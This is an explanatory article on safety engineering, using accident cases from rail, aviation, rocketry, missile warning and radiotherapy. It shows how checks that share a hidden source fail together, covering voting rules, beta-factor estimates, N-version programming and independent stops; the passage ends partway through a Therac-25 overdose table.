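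Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself because a train had requested a stretch of track already allocated to another train. It restarted as a precaution whenever it met a situation it could not resolve, which happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory, and the GEST server was supposed to send a stored copy. This time the server sent nothing because its Operation thread had failed, probably while trying to read a corrupted database.

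The same failure stopped new data from reaching the terminal. The terminal kept displaying the data from before the restart, when all seven restrictions had been in force, so every flag was green. The server should have kept the button for resuming the train service inactive until its own comparison succeeded, but the button became active anyway.

The signallers' instructions required them to compare the screen with a printed list beside the terminal before pressing the button. The list was an independent record of which restrictions ought to be in force, but the screen was their only evidence of which restrictions the radio block centre held. Checking all seven entries carefully would therefore have led a signaller to the same wrong conclusion as glancing at them.

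The fault left traces elsewhere. Laboratory tests showed that the server would have briefly displayed an "unknown exception" message on a support terminal in an equipment room, where nobody normally works. Neither the signallers' training nor the manual mentioned such messages. In a normal restart, the flags turn red, vanish, and come back green one at a time, whereas after this fault they come back all at once. Nobody had asked the signallers to watch for that. They would have discovered the problem if they had tried to enter a new restriction, but they had no reason to enter one.

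### How three organisations missed it

The safety design depended on the signallers' comparison. European standards grade safety equipment in four levels. The radio block centre had to meet the highest, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The GEST system met only the second of the four. Its designer, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers to make up the difference, which they could do only if the display did not depend on the upload.

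Ansaldo's engineers in France specified that the terminal must constantly show the restrictions actually in force, but they did not specify that the returning data must take a different path from the outgoing data. Programmers in Spain wrote the software, and RAIB thinks they probably did not know about the need for separate paths. The hazard log also required the displayed data always to match the data in the radio block centre, but the test meant to confirm this did not check it. Ansaldo could not produce any written analysis of what would happen if one thread failed.

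Network Rail, which owns the line and was the client, reviewed the safety documents and countersigned one that declared GEST suitable. Its expert groups had no instructions to examine the GEST specifications critically. RAIB concluded that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to do so at the time.

Most of the safety argument for the Welsh version of GEST came from a high-speed line in eastern France. The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, objected that it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version, and placed the objection in its most serious category. Ansaldo replied that the French railway had not asked for a separate safety case for GEST, and instead supplied that railway's comments on the wider signalling system. The assessor accepted them and closed the objection.

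The French system was still unfinished when this happened. Before it opened, its designers moved the temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart, so that track maintenance staff in another building would not have to check them after every restart. The change also happened to remove the danger. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers' check already covered restarts. This reasoning was circular because the check relied on the display, which was unreliable without the change.

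An assurance document is also a report, so its sources can be drawn in the same way. The designer's claim, the client's signature and the assessor's acceptance all traced back to paperwork from an unfinished project in France. None of them traced back to the Operation thread itself.

A tracer can see from the two-line drawing above that both paths pass through the same box, even without knowing how the software inside it works. To find the single thread, RAIB needed Ansaldo's successor, Hitachi STS, to reverse-engineer the software and build a replica of the control centre's system. In the statement that accompanied RAIB's report, Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, compared such systems to connected "black boxes" and said that it can be hard to know how each one really works, especially if it comes from another application. But the drawing is enough to raise the question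 of whether the two functions inside the box fail separately, and if the designer cannot show that they do, the sensible assumption is that they fail together.

### The driver and the test train

At about 10:02 the fourth train of the morning passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with the information on his screen. Drivers on the line have to read a weekly notice that lists the temporary restrictions, and report any that do not appear in the cab. The notice had not come through the GEST server, so a driver who remembered it had an independent check, but a weak one. Three drivers had already been over the same track without reporting anything, and the fourth made his report only after passing the restriction. RAIB noted that drivers rely heavily on the speed shown in the cab, which may override what they remember from the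 notice.

Technicians restarted the equipment several times without success, then deleted the database and re-entered the restrictions by hand. The terminal showed them as loaded, but this time nobody relied on it. A test train went over the line at reduced speed while its driver confirmed that each restriction appeared in the cab. This check takes its information from the cab, where the restriction has to work, so it also covers every earlier step. It is slow, though, and normal service did not resume until 15:50. During the repairs, staff overwrote the logs that might have confirmed what had gone wrong, so the corrupted database remains only the probable cause.

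At first the control centre required manual entry and a test train after every restart. It later replaced these with a second, deliberate restart, during which staff check the upload and then verify it on a data logger connected to the system's internal data lines. The logger does not get its data from the Operation thread. Maintenance staff also check every day that the restrictions are reaching trains. A software update in March 2019 removed the cause of that kind of restart. RAIB still recommended a technical solution so that signallers would not have to verify automatic uploads. It suggested that either separate data paths or a monitor on the thread would have prevented the incident.

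### Aeroperú 603: asking someone else

A shared link is harder to notice when the check comes from another person. Shortly after midnight on 2 October 1996, Aeroperú flight 603, a Boeing 757, took off from Lima for Santiago. Peru's Accident Investigation Board recorded that it hit the sea at 01:11:30, 48 nautical miles north-west of Lima. All 70 people on board died.

Before polishing the fuselage, maintenance workers taped over its static ports, the small openings through which the instruments sense outside air pressure, and nobody removed the tape before the flight. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-96-141* (1996) reports that all three ports on the left side were still covered with masking tape when divers and salvage crews recovered that part of the wreckage. The captain had walked round the aircraft before departure without seeing the tape. Albright's *Case Study AeroPerú 603*, a pilot's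 analysis that quotes the official report and the cockpit recording, notes that the ports were about 15 feet above the ground and that the tape matched the surrounding surface.

The captain's, first officer's and standby instruments had separate probes and ports, and each pilot's display had its own computer. The same polishing job affected all three sets of instruments, but they would look like independent sources on a wiring diagram. This is a good reason to include maintenance work on the diagram.

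An altimeter converts static pressure into height. An airspeed indicator uses the difference between static pressure and the pressure of oncoming air in a forward-facing tube. As the NTSB explains, a partly blocked static port makes the measured static pressure lag behind the true value, so both readings are too low in a climb and too high in a descent. When the aircraft hit the water, the captain's instruments showed about 9,500 feet and 450 knots, but Albright gives the flight recorder's speed as 260 knots.

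A rough calculation shows that one fault can account for both errors. In a standard atmosphere, the pressure is 1,013 hectopascals at sea level and about 710 at 9,500 feet, so the static pressure reaching the instruments was about 300 hectopascals too low. At 260 knots, the oncoming air adds about 110. The airspeed indicator was therefore responding to a difference of more than 400 hectopascals, which corresponds to roughly 470 knots.

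The crew realised within seconds of take-off that the altimeters had stuck, and they asked the air traffic controller for their altitude. At 00:46 the first officer asked him to confirm 4,000 feet, and he did. But his figure came from the aircraft's own transponder. Ladkin explains, citing *Aviation Week*, that the transponder got it from the same static ports as the altimeters, so the controller was reading the crew's own false altitude back to them. They last asked 44 seconds before the aircraft first struck the water, and he answered 9,700 feet.

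He also gave the crew a speed, which came from the movement of the aircraft's radar echo across his screen and did not depend on the ports. He was therefore giving them one independent figure and one worthless one, sometimes in the same sentence.

| Report | Where it came from | Depended on the static ports? |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeters | Air pressure at the ports | Yes |
| Airspeed indicators and overspeed warning | Oncoming air pressure minus pressure at the ports | Yes |
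| Controller's altitude | The aircraft's transponder | Yes |
| Controller's speed | Movement of the radar echo | No |
| Stall warning (stick shaker) | Angle-of-attack vanes | No |
| "Too low, terrain" | Radio altimeter, which times an echo from the surface | No |
| Artificial horizons | Motion sensors inside the aircraft | No |

With this table, the crew could have ignored the three reports that depended on the ports and flown by the other four. Instead, they had to work out from memory which reports to trust while the overspeed and stall warnings sounded together. At one point the instruments read 370 knots and the controller reported a ground speed of 220. At the altitude the crew believed they were flying, an indicated 370 knots would mean a true airspeed of more than 400, so both figures could be right only with a headwind of about 200 knots. The surface wind had been calm at take-off.

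The captain dismissed the stall warning as "fictitious". When the terrain warning sounded, the crew asked whether they were over land, and the controller correctly told them they were over the sea. A radio altimeter measures height above water just as well as above land, but the controller's answer seemed to discredit the warning. *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the investigation, confirms that the stall and terrain warnings were working correctly and that the crew did not use their radio altimeters.

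The controller's altitude matched the altimeters but did not confirm them, because it came from the aircraft's own transponder and repeated the same false reading. Albright recommends that pilots memorise a few combinations of nose angle and engine thrust that will keep their aircraft flying safely, for example 10 to 15 degrees nose-up with take-off thrust in the initial climb. These settings depend on the horizon and the engine instruments, and they give a crew time to sort out the other readings. A controller could also help by adding "from your transponder" whenever he reads back an altitude to a crew in trouble. Twenty-two years after this accident, the first officer of Lion Air 610 also asked a controller for his aircraft's altitude.

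### False missile warnings

The designers of the American missile warning system deliberately gave it two chains of information that started from different physical signals. Satellites detected the infrared radiation from a missile's burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground tracked the missile itself. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this cross-check a fundamental design feature. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado analysed the data and passed the results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts.

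The direct lines proved useful at 02:26 on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon also began to receive warnings. No one was hurt, and no weapon left the ground.

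All the false data had arrived on the line from NORAD. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the launches followed no logical sequence and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The first reason depended on the independent lines, while the other two depended on people who knew what an attack should look like.

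The fault was in a device that prepared outgoing messages after all the analysis was done. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own staff, who had the best view of the sensors, could not see the messages they were sending. The fault returned on 6 June while staff were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

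NORAD removed the missile numbers from the test message, gave its command post a display of what it was transmitting, and added software to compare each outgoing message with the original. SAC had ordered its duty officer to alert the ground force at any indication of an attack. It now required him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors first. This independent source had been available all along, but the old instructions did not require him to wait for it. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that the chip had cost 46 cents and that the remedies for it and for lax testing had cost over 16 million dollars.

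The lax testing refers to an incident on 9 November 1979. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says that test data entered the live system by mistake and produced signs of a mass raid. These data were harder for people to recognise as false than the random twos of 1980, because test data for an attack are supposed to look like an attack. By most later accounts, officers established that the alarm was false by contacting the sensor stations, which had detected no launches. If so, the independent sensors played a larger part in identifying the false alarm in 1979 than in 1980. NORAD afterwards built a separate test centre away from the operational computers, which removed the link between testing and the live system.

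On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile and then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to rely almost entirely on judgment because he had to report before ground radars could confirm or refute the warning. He reported a false alarm. He later said that he did not expect an attack to begin with so few missiles and that he distrusted the new system. The usual explanation is that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds. On that account, the chain was intact and led back to a real source of infrared, but the source was not a missile. Hart and Goldwater had described the same weakness in the American satellites, which were so sensitive that various things in the atmosphere and on the ground could resemble a launch. A second satellite of the same type might produce the same false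 alarm. A radar would not register sunlight as a missile, but it would need several more minutes.

How close any of these alarms came to causing a war is uncertain. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alerts had not brought the United States close to war, because the human part of the system had worked. The GAO said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions may be fair, since starting bomber engines can be premature and still be far from dropping a bomb. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond, and they might have waited for the radars to confirm it.

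The officers' readiness to disbelieve alarms also carried a risk. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about signals that turned out to be harmless or about changes to the sensors. People with that much practice get good at recognising false alarms, and may come to expect them. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had preceded it. The June alerts are not evidence either way, because every alarm the officers dismissed was false.

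## Combining redundant sensors and computers

After tracing sources, a designer may have two or three instruments that share very little, but someone must still decide what the system does when they disagree. Suppose the pipeline company fits its petrol tank with several gauges, each with its own float. A single gauge cannot reveal its own error. If two gauges disagree, at least one is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. If one of three gauges disagrees with the other two, it is probably faulty, and the system can ignore it and carry on.

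Under one-of-two voting, the inlet valve closes if either gauge reads high. Under two-of-two voting, it closes only if both read high, and under two-of-three voting, it closes if at least two of three gauges read high.

The system can miss a danger, leaving the valve open when the tank is full, or cause a false trip, closing the valve when there is plenty of room. Suppose each gauge has a probability of 0.001 of making each type of error during a delivery, and that the gauges fail independently. One-of-two misses the danger only if both gauges do, which has a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But either gauge can cause a false trip, so false trips happen about 2,000 times in a million. Two-of-two has the reverse rates, with about 2,000 missed dangers and one false trip in a million. Two-of-three fails if any two gauges make the same error, and since three gauges make three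 pairs, each type of error happens about three times in a million.

| Rule | Missed dangers per million | False trips per million |
|---|---|---|
| One gauge | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One-of-two | 1 | 2,000 |
| Two-of-two | 2,000 | 1 |
| Two-of-three | 3 | 3 |

Two-of-three is the only rule that does well in both columns, though it is the best in neither. The tank doesn't need it, because a false trip there only delays a delivery, and one-of-two is cheaper and slightly safer. Two-of-two suits an action that is dangerous when it is not needed, and the redesigned MCAS on the 737 MAX works roughly this way. An aircraft's flight controls usually need three channels or more, because it is dangerous both to lose them and to have them act on a false reading.

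If a system has a safe state, two channels can be enough even if nobody knows which is wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg in which two separately written programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between two programs disconnects the control system for the slats and flaps, and the pilots land using a backup procedure.

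### Common causes and the beta factor

These calculations assume that the channels fail independently. They also leave out any components the channels share by design, such as the valve, the voting unit or, on the Cambrian Coast line, the server that handled both the upload and the check.

Engineers often allow for shared causes with a single number, the *beta factor* (β), which is the fraction of a channel's failures that disable all the channels at once. Take three sensors, each with a probability of 0.001 of failing per flight, and suppose that β is 5%. Under two-of-three voting:

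- Failures common to all three: 0.05 × 0.001 = 50 in a million
- Independent failures of any two: 3 × (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 3 in a million
- Total: about 53 in a million

If β were zero, the total would be 3 in a million. With a 5% share of common failures, the total is almost 18 times as high, and common failures account for about 95% of it.

More sensors would hardly help. With five sensors and a three-of-five rule, independent failures would defeat the vote less than once in a hundred million flights, but common failures would still defeat it on 50 flights in a million. Halving β would reduce the total to about 28 in a million. β would have to be below about 0.3% for common failures to defeat the vote less often than independent ones in this example.

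Money is therefore usually better spent on making the channels different than on adding more of the same. Sludge that jams a float does not affect a radar gauge, so the company could equip the tank with a float, a radar gauge in the roof and a pressure gauge at the bottom. It could also have different technicians service them on different days.

β is hard to estimate because common failures are rare and few organisations have enough records to count them. Engineers often estimate it instead by scoring a design against a checklist of features such as physical separation and different types of equipment. The total is almost proportional to β, so if the true value is 10% rather than 5%, the system will fail nearly twice as often as calculated. In its simplest form, the model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, although losing two is enough to defeat a two-of-three vote.

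### XL Airways 888T: two frozen sensors against one

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 leased to XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan, in southern France, on a flight to check its systems before the airline returned it to its owner. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors. AINonline's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that France's BEA found technicians had earlier rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors properly. Water got into two of them and froze at altitude. According to *XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008), both sensors stopped moving in level flight at about 32,000 feet and did not move again.

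An A320's computers normally prevent the pilots from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the two blocked sensors disabled this protection. They had frozen at similar values, so the computers used their readings and rejected the correct reading from the third sensor.

The frozen readings would have looked normal in cruise, when the angle of attack hardly changes. They became dangerous when the aircraft slowed down, because an aircraft in level flight must raise its angle of attack as it loses speed. The crew slowed deliberately, at a fairly low altitude, to trigger the protection. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by BEA investigators, describes them as demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. A crew checking it would have wanted plenty of height and a minimum speed at which to abandon the test. The Flight Safety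 Foundation says the pilots did not know the sensors were blocked. They kept slowing down, the aircraft stalled, and all seven people on board died.

The computers may not have ignored the third sensor completely. On a pilots' forum, two contributors writing as BOAC and NigelOnDraft (2010) argued over whether the computers had outvoted it, since it had apparently set off the stall warning. They may both have been right, because a protection and a warning can use different voting rules. Requiring a majority makes sense for a protection that overrides the pilots, but designers may let a single sensor set off a warning and accept more false alarms, because a warning leaves the pilots in control.

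One maintenance job had disabled several instruments, as on Aeroperú 603. Voting on their readings at one moment could not expose the fault. A test of each sensor's behaviour over time, like those Boeing later developed for the 737 MAX, might have exposed it, because two angle-of-attack readings that stay constant while an aircraft slows in level flight are almost certainly wrong.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: a backup that never took over

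Some redundant systems use a standby channel instead of voting. The standby takes over if the active channel signals a fault. This works only for faults that the active channel can detect in itself.

The Boeing 737-800 that Turkish Airlines flew to Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 had two radio altimeters. Its autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the height from the left one. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that each altimeter's computer labelled its readings "normal", "fail warn" if it had found a fault, or "non computed data" if the radio signal was too weak to use. The autothrottle would switch to the right altimeter only if the left one's computer detected an error.

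During the approach, the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and labelled it "normal". Even an aircraft standing on the runway should show between −2 and −6 feet, but −8 was within the altimeter's design range. The right altimeter was working, and the first officer's display showed the correct height.

Below 27 feet, with the flaps out and certain other conditions met, the autothrottle reduces thrust to idle for the touchdown. This time it did so as the aircraft was descending from 2,000 feet. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter and following the glide path, the ideal line of descent to the runway. As the speed fell, it raised the nose to stay on that line. The autothrottle and autopilot were using different heights, and neither system compared them.

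The idle thrust did not look odd at first, because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the glide path and it had to slow down and descend anyway. The word "RETARD" appeared on both pilots' displays, but they were busy with the landing checklist and did not react to it or to the falling speed. The stick shaker started at 460 feet, nearly a minute and a half after the thrust went to idle. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, the captain took over, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back. Nine seconds after the stick shaker started, somebody pushed them fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled. Nine people died, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

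A simple comparison of the two heights should have kept the engines from going to idle. Software for a different make of autothrottle already included one, and allowed the idle mode only if the heights were within 20 feet of each other. The software did not have to identify the faulty altimeter, because it could block the mode whenever the heights disagreed and leave the pilots to reduce thrust by hand for landing. New aircraft had the comparison from 2006, but about 1,200 older ones, including this one, could not use that software, and no aviation authority made it mandatory. The Dutch Safety Board also found in tests that the comparison did not always prevent the unwanted mode.

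Boeing estimated that in 2008, radio altimeters on this family of aircraft stopped working or displayed an error message about 2,075 times, and gave a wrong height without any failure warning 456 times. By these estimates, self-diagnosis missed nearly a fifth of the failures, and a backup that switches on only after a fault signal would not have helped in those cases.

### Ariane 5: two copies of the same mistake

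On the uncrewed first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, self-diagnosis worked but led to the loss of the mission. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes two units with identical hardware and software that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. One was active, while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

Both units were running a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers had carried it over from Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number exceeded that limit.

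The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which interpreted them as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket veered, began to break up and destroyed itself.

Both units were physically sound. The specification required a processor to stop after any software exception (an error such as this failed conversion), on the assumption that the cause would be a random hardware failure and the other unit would be healthy. But β is close to 100% for a design fault in software that both units run on nearly the same inputs, so the second unit could have protected the rocket against a broken circuit but not against this fault.

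Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in this way and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, believing that the values were physically limited or had a large margin. Nobody had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data. A rough estimate of the attitude would have been much better than none, because a rocket in flight has no safe state to fall back on.

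### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An obvious remedy is to have different programmers or teams write the software for each channel, working separately from the same specification. In this approach, called *N-version programming*, computers run all the programs and a voter takes the majority result. Its main advocate, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), conjectured that two programs written separately would be unlikely to go wrong at the same point. Some engineers went further and calculated reliability as if the programs failed independently.

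Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor, working through 15 conditions and producing 241 yes-or-no results. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. After they tested their own programs, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random cases.

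Twenty-seven programs passed, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. The experimenters ran each on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of the 241 results was wrong. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of operation.

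Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

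Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them.

The experimenters found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but sometimes gives the wrong answer on a computer with limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, but other programmers checked for only one of these cases. The specification was clear on both matters. Different programmers made mistakes on the same parts of the problem because those parts were harder.

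### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes each objection.

The critics mainly complained that this had not been proper N-version programming. They thought a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted, and that 200 acceptance cases were too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested the programs first, and that the results were better than any UCLA had published. They agreed their procedure was inadequate for life-critical software, but pointed out that nobody had shown that stricter testing makes failures less likely to coincide.

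The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one of the 82 faults found before acceptance had an identical counterpart in another program. This does not show that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson noted that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had apparently not measured how often this happened. A team led by NASA measured it with 20 programs written at four universities, using a method close to UCLA's. The team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently.

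Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if two of three programs give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and the system does not produce a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces nothing when it is needed has failed. Joseph has a good point where the system has a safe state, such as a railway signal turning red, but a rocket in flight has no such state. His objection matters less for this experiment because two programs that both get the same yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer.

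The criticism about scale is partly fair. Knight and Leveson's programs were a few hundred lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But UCLA's program was also written by students and was only about 1,300 lines long. Its specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ. None of these objections refutes Knight and Leveson's claim, which was only that independence did not hold for the problem they tested.

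### What diversity in software still buys

The experiment also showed a benefit from N-version programming. In their reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three that vote, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been roughly one in a million rather than 40 in a million. The measured rate is about what the beta-factor formula gives if β is between 5 and 6%. That value comes from one small problem and should not be used in other calculations, but it shows that the 5% in the earlier example is not pessimistic.

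Much of the benefit of voting comes from outvoting individual slips. One student typed the wrong index in a single line, which made the program fail 1,297 times. Two other programs without that slip would usually have outvoted it. Voting helps little when the individual programs are poor. In an earlier experiment by Kelly, single programs failed 27% of the time and groups of three still failed 20% of the time, though the inputs may have been unusually difficult.

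Separately written programs can also help detect errors, as in the Gothenburg signals. Developers sometimes test such programs against each other by running both on thousands of inputs and investigating every difference. This is an inexpensive way to find mistakes, but it misses any that both programs share, so agreement does not prove that the answer is right.

Diversity cannot justify a claim that a critical aircraft system meets the failure rate regulators want, around one failure in a billion hours. Multiplying the modest failure rates of three programs can produce a figure that low, but the calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at such low rates. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and joint failures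 would be even rarer than the failures of each program.

Cost used to be the other main obstacle, since three programs cost roughly three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program now that large language models can write them cheaply. Twenty-seven programs from one model might well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. This would be easy to test by running them on a million inputs and counting the shared failures.

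Knight and Leveson would not have made N-version programming their first choice for safety. They suggested comparing it with spending the same money on better testing or on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Neither separate programmers nor a formal proof will help if the specification is wrong. Ariane 5's specification left out the trajectory, so a second team working from it would have had no better reason to expect the large number, though it might have protected the conversion by luck or habit.

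Giving redundant computers data from different kinds of sensors can protect more than having different programmers write their software. On the Turkish flight, even a crude comparison of the radio altimeter with the pressure altimeter, which works on another principle, would have shown that the aircraft was well above the ground.

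## Adding a stop that does not rely on the system it stops

Redundant sensors do not help if the computer that reads them gives the wrong command. Designers guard against that with a separate device. If the process crosses a limit, the device forces it into its safe state, whatever the main system is doing. The device needs its own sensor, logic and power to reach the safe state.

The petrol tank's high-level float is already a separate sensor. The company could wire it to a relay that holds open a second inlet valve. When the float rises, the relay releases the valve and a spring shuts it. The spring also shuts the valve in a power cut. Running this logic on the control-room computer would make the stop fail whenever the computer crashed, and using the main valve would make it fail whenever that valve stuck open.

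Radiotherapy rooms usually have an interlock on the door, a switch that cuts off the beam when the door opens. An engineer can test it in a few minutes. Software that checks the door usually does the same job, but it shares a processor, memory and perhaps a programmer with the code that turns on the beam.

A *watchdog timer* protects against a computer that has stopped working. It is a separate circuit that counts down, say from one second, and the computer has to reset the count before it reaches zero. If the computer freezes, the count runs out, and the circuit restarts the computer or cuts power to the equipment the computer controls. A watchdog cannot detect a program that runs on schedule but gives wrong commands. It can also miss a partial failure. On the Cambrian Coast line, one thread of the GEST server failed while other parts kept running, so a watchdog would not have tripped if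 those other parts could reset it. The computer should be able to reset the count only while every task that matters for safety is still running.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Some processes cannot simply stop, and some complex controllers perform so much better than simple ones that nobody wants to give them up. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture* for such cases. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

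An advanced controller, which may be too complicated for anyone to verify, normally runs the process. A baseline controller does the job less well but is simple enough to verify. A decision module monitors the process and switches to the baseline controller if leaving the advanced one in control could lead to harm. The module only has to establish that the baseline controller could still recover after a command, not judge whether the command is good.

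Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and the baseline controller can brake it to a hover at 5 metres per second squared. Braking takes 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 metres. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the drone can travel another metre between checks, so the module has to take over at least 11 metres from the wall. It must do so even if the advanced controller was about to turn away in time. At 20 metres per second, the module has to take over at least 42 metres from the wall.

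Sha's reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* is relevant to the argument about N-version programming. Foo, in slides on the paper, summarises Sha as saying that reliability depends less on how diverse the components are than on one simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going.

Mehmood (2021) points out that the original design relies on both the core (the baseline controller) and the switch (the decision module) being correct. The paper proposes a version in which the decision module still has to be correct, but the baseline controller can also be unverified. The baseline controller supplies a sequence of recovery commands, and the decision module checks the sequence and stores it for use when needed.

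Simplex also does not automatically satisfy the rule about sensors. If the decision module and both controllers use the same false reading, the module may fail to switch, and even if it switches, the baseline controller may do no better. Physical damage is another problem, because a proof that the baseline controller can recover assumes that the machine responds as expected. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor for unexpected behaviour and a more robust baseline controller, which together handle some physical failures as well as software ones.

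### How the Therac-25 differed from earlier machines

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, but they could not get detailed information about how AECL had developed the software.

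The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons. For deeper ones, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which then passed through a filter that evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much of the radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current. A rotating turntable carried the equipment for each kind of treatment:

- In the electron position, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration.
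- In the X-ray position, the target and filter stood in the beam's path.
- In the "field-light" position, a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam itself was supposed to be off.

The main danger was a beam at X-ray current without the X-ray equipment in its path.

AECL had built two earlier machines with a French company, CGR. Both were based on older machines that could work without a computer, and they kept their hardware interlocks when the companies added a computer. One of them, the Therac-20, had separate circuits to monitor how the electron beam was spread, as well as mechanical interlocks. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these protections on the Therac-25. Its computer positioned the turntable, checked the position through three small switches, and turned on the beam. A software error could therefore create the danger and disable the protection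 against it.

Relays cost money and, unlike software, wear out, so replacing the interlocks made some sense. But Leveson and Turner argue that hardware fails in fewer ways, so engineers can protect against its failures more easily, and that design errors in software are much harder to find. One programmer had written the Therac-25's software over several years, reusing parts from the earlier machines and leaving very little documentation. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability of "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in 100 billion and did not explain the figure.

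### The six overdoses

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of the machines. A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. A whole-body dose of 500 rads kills about half the people who receive it, though the effect of a larger dose to a small area depends on the tissue.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | What happened to the patient |
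|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Needed surgery and skin grafts; minor disability |
| 21 March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications after five months |
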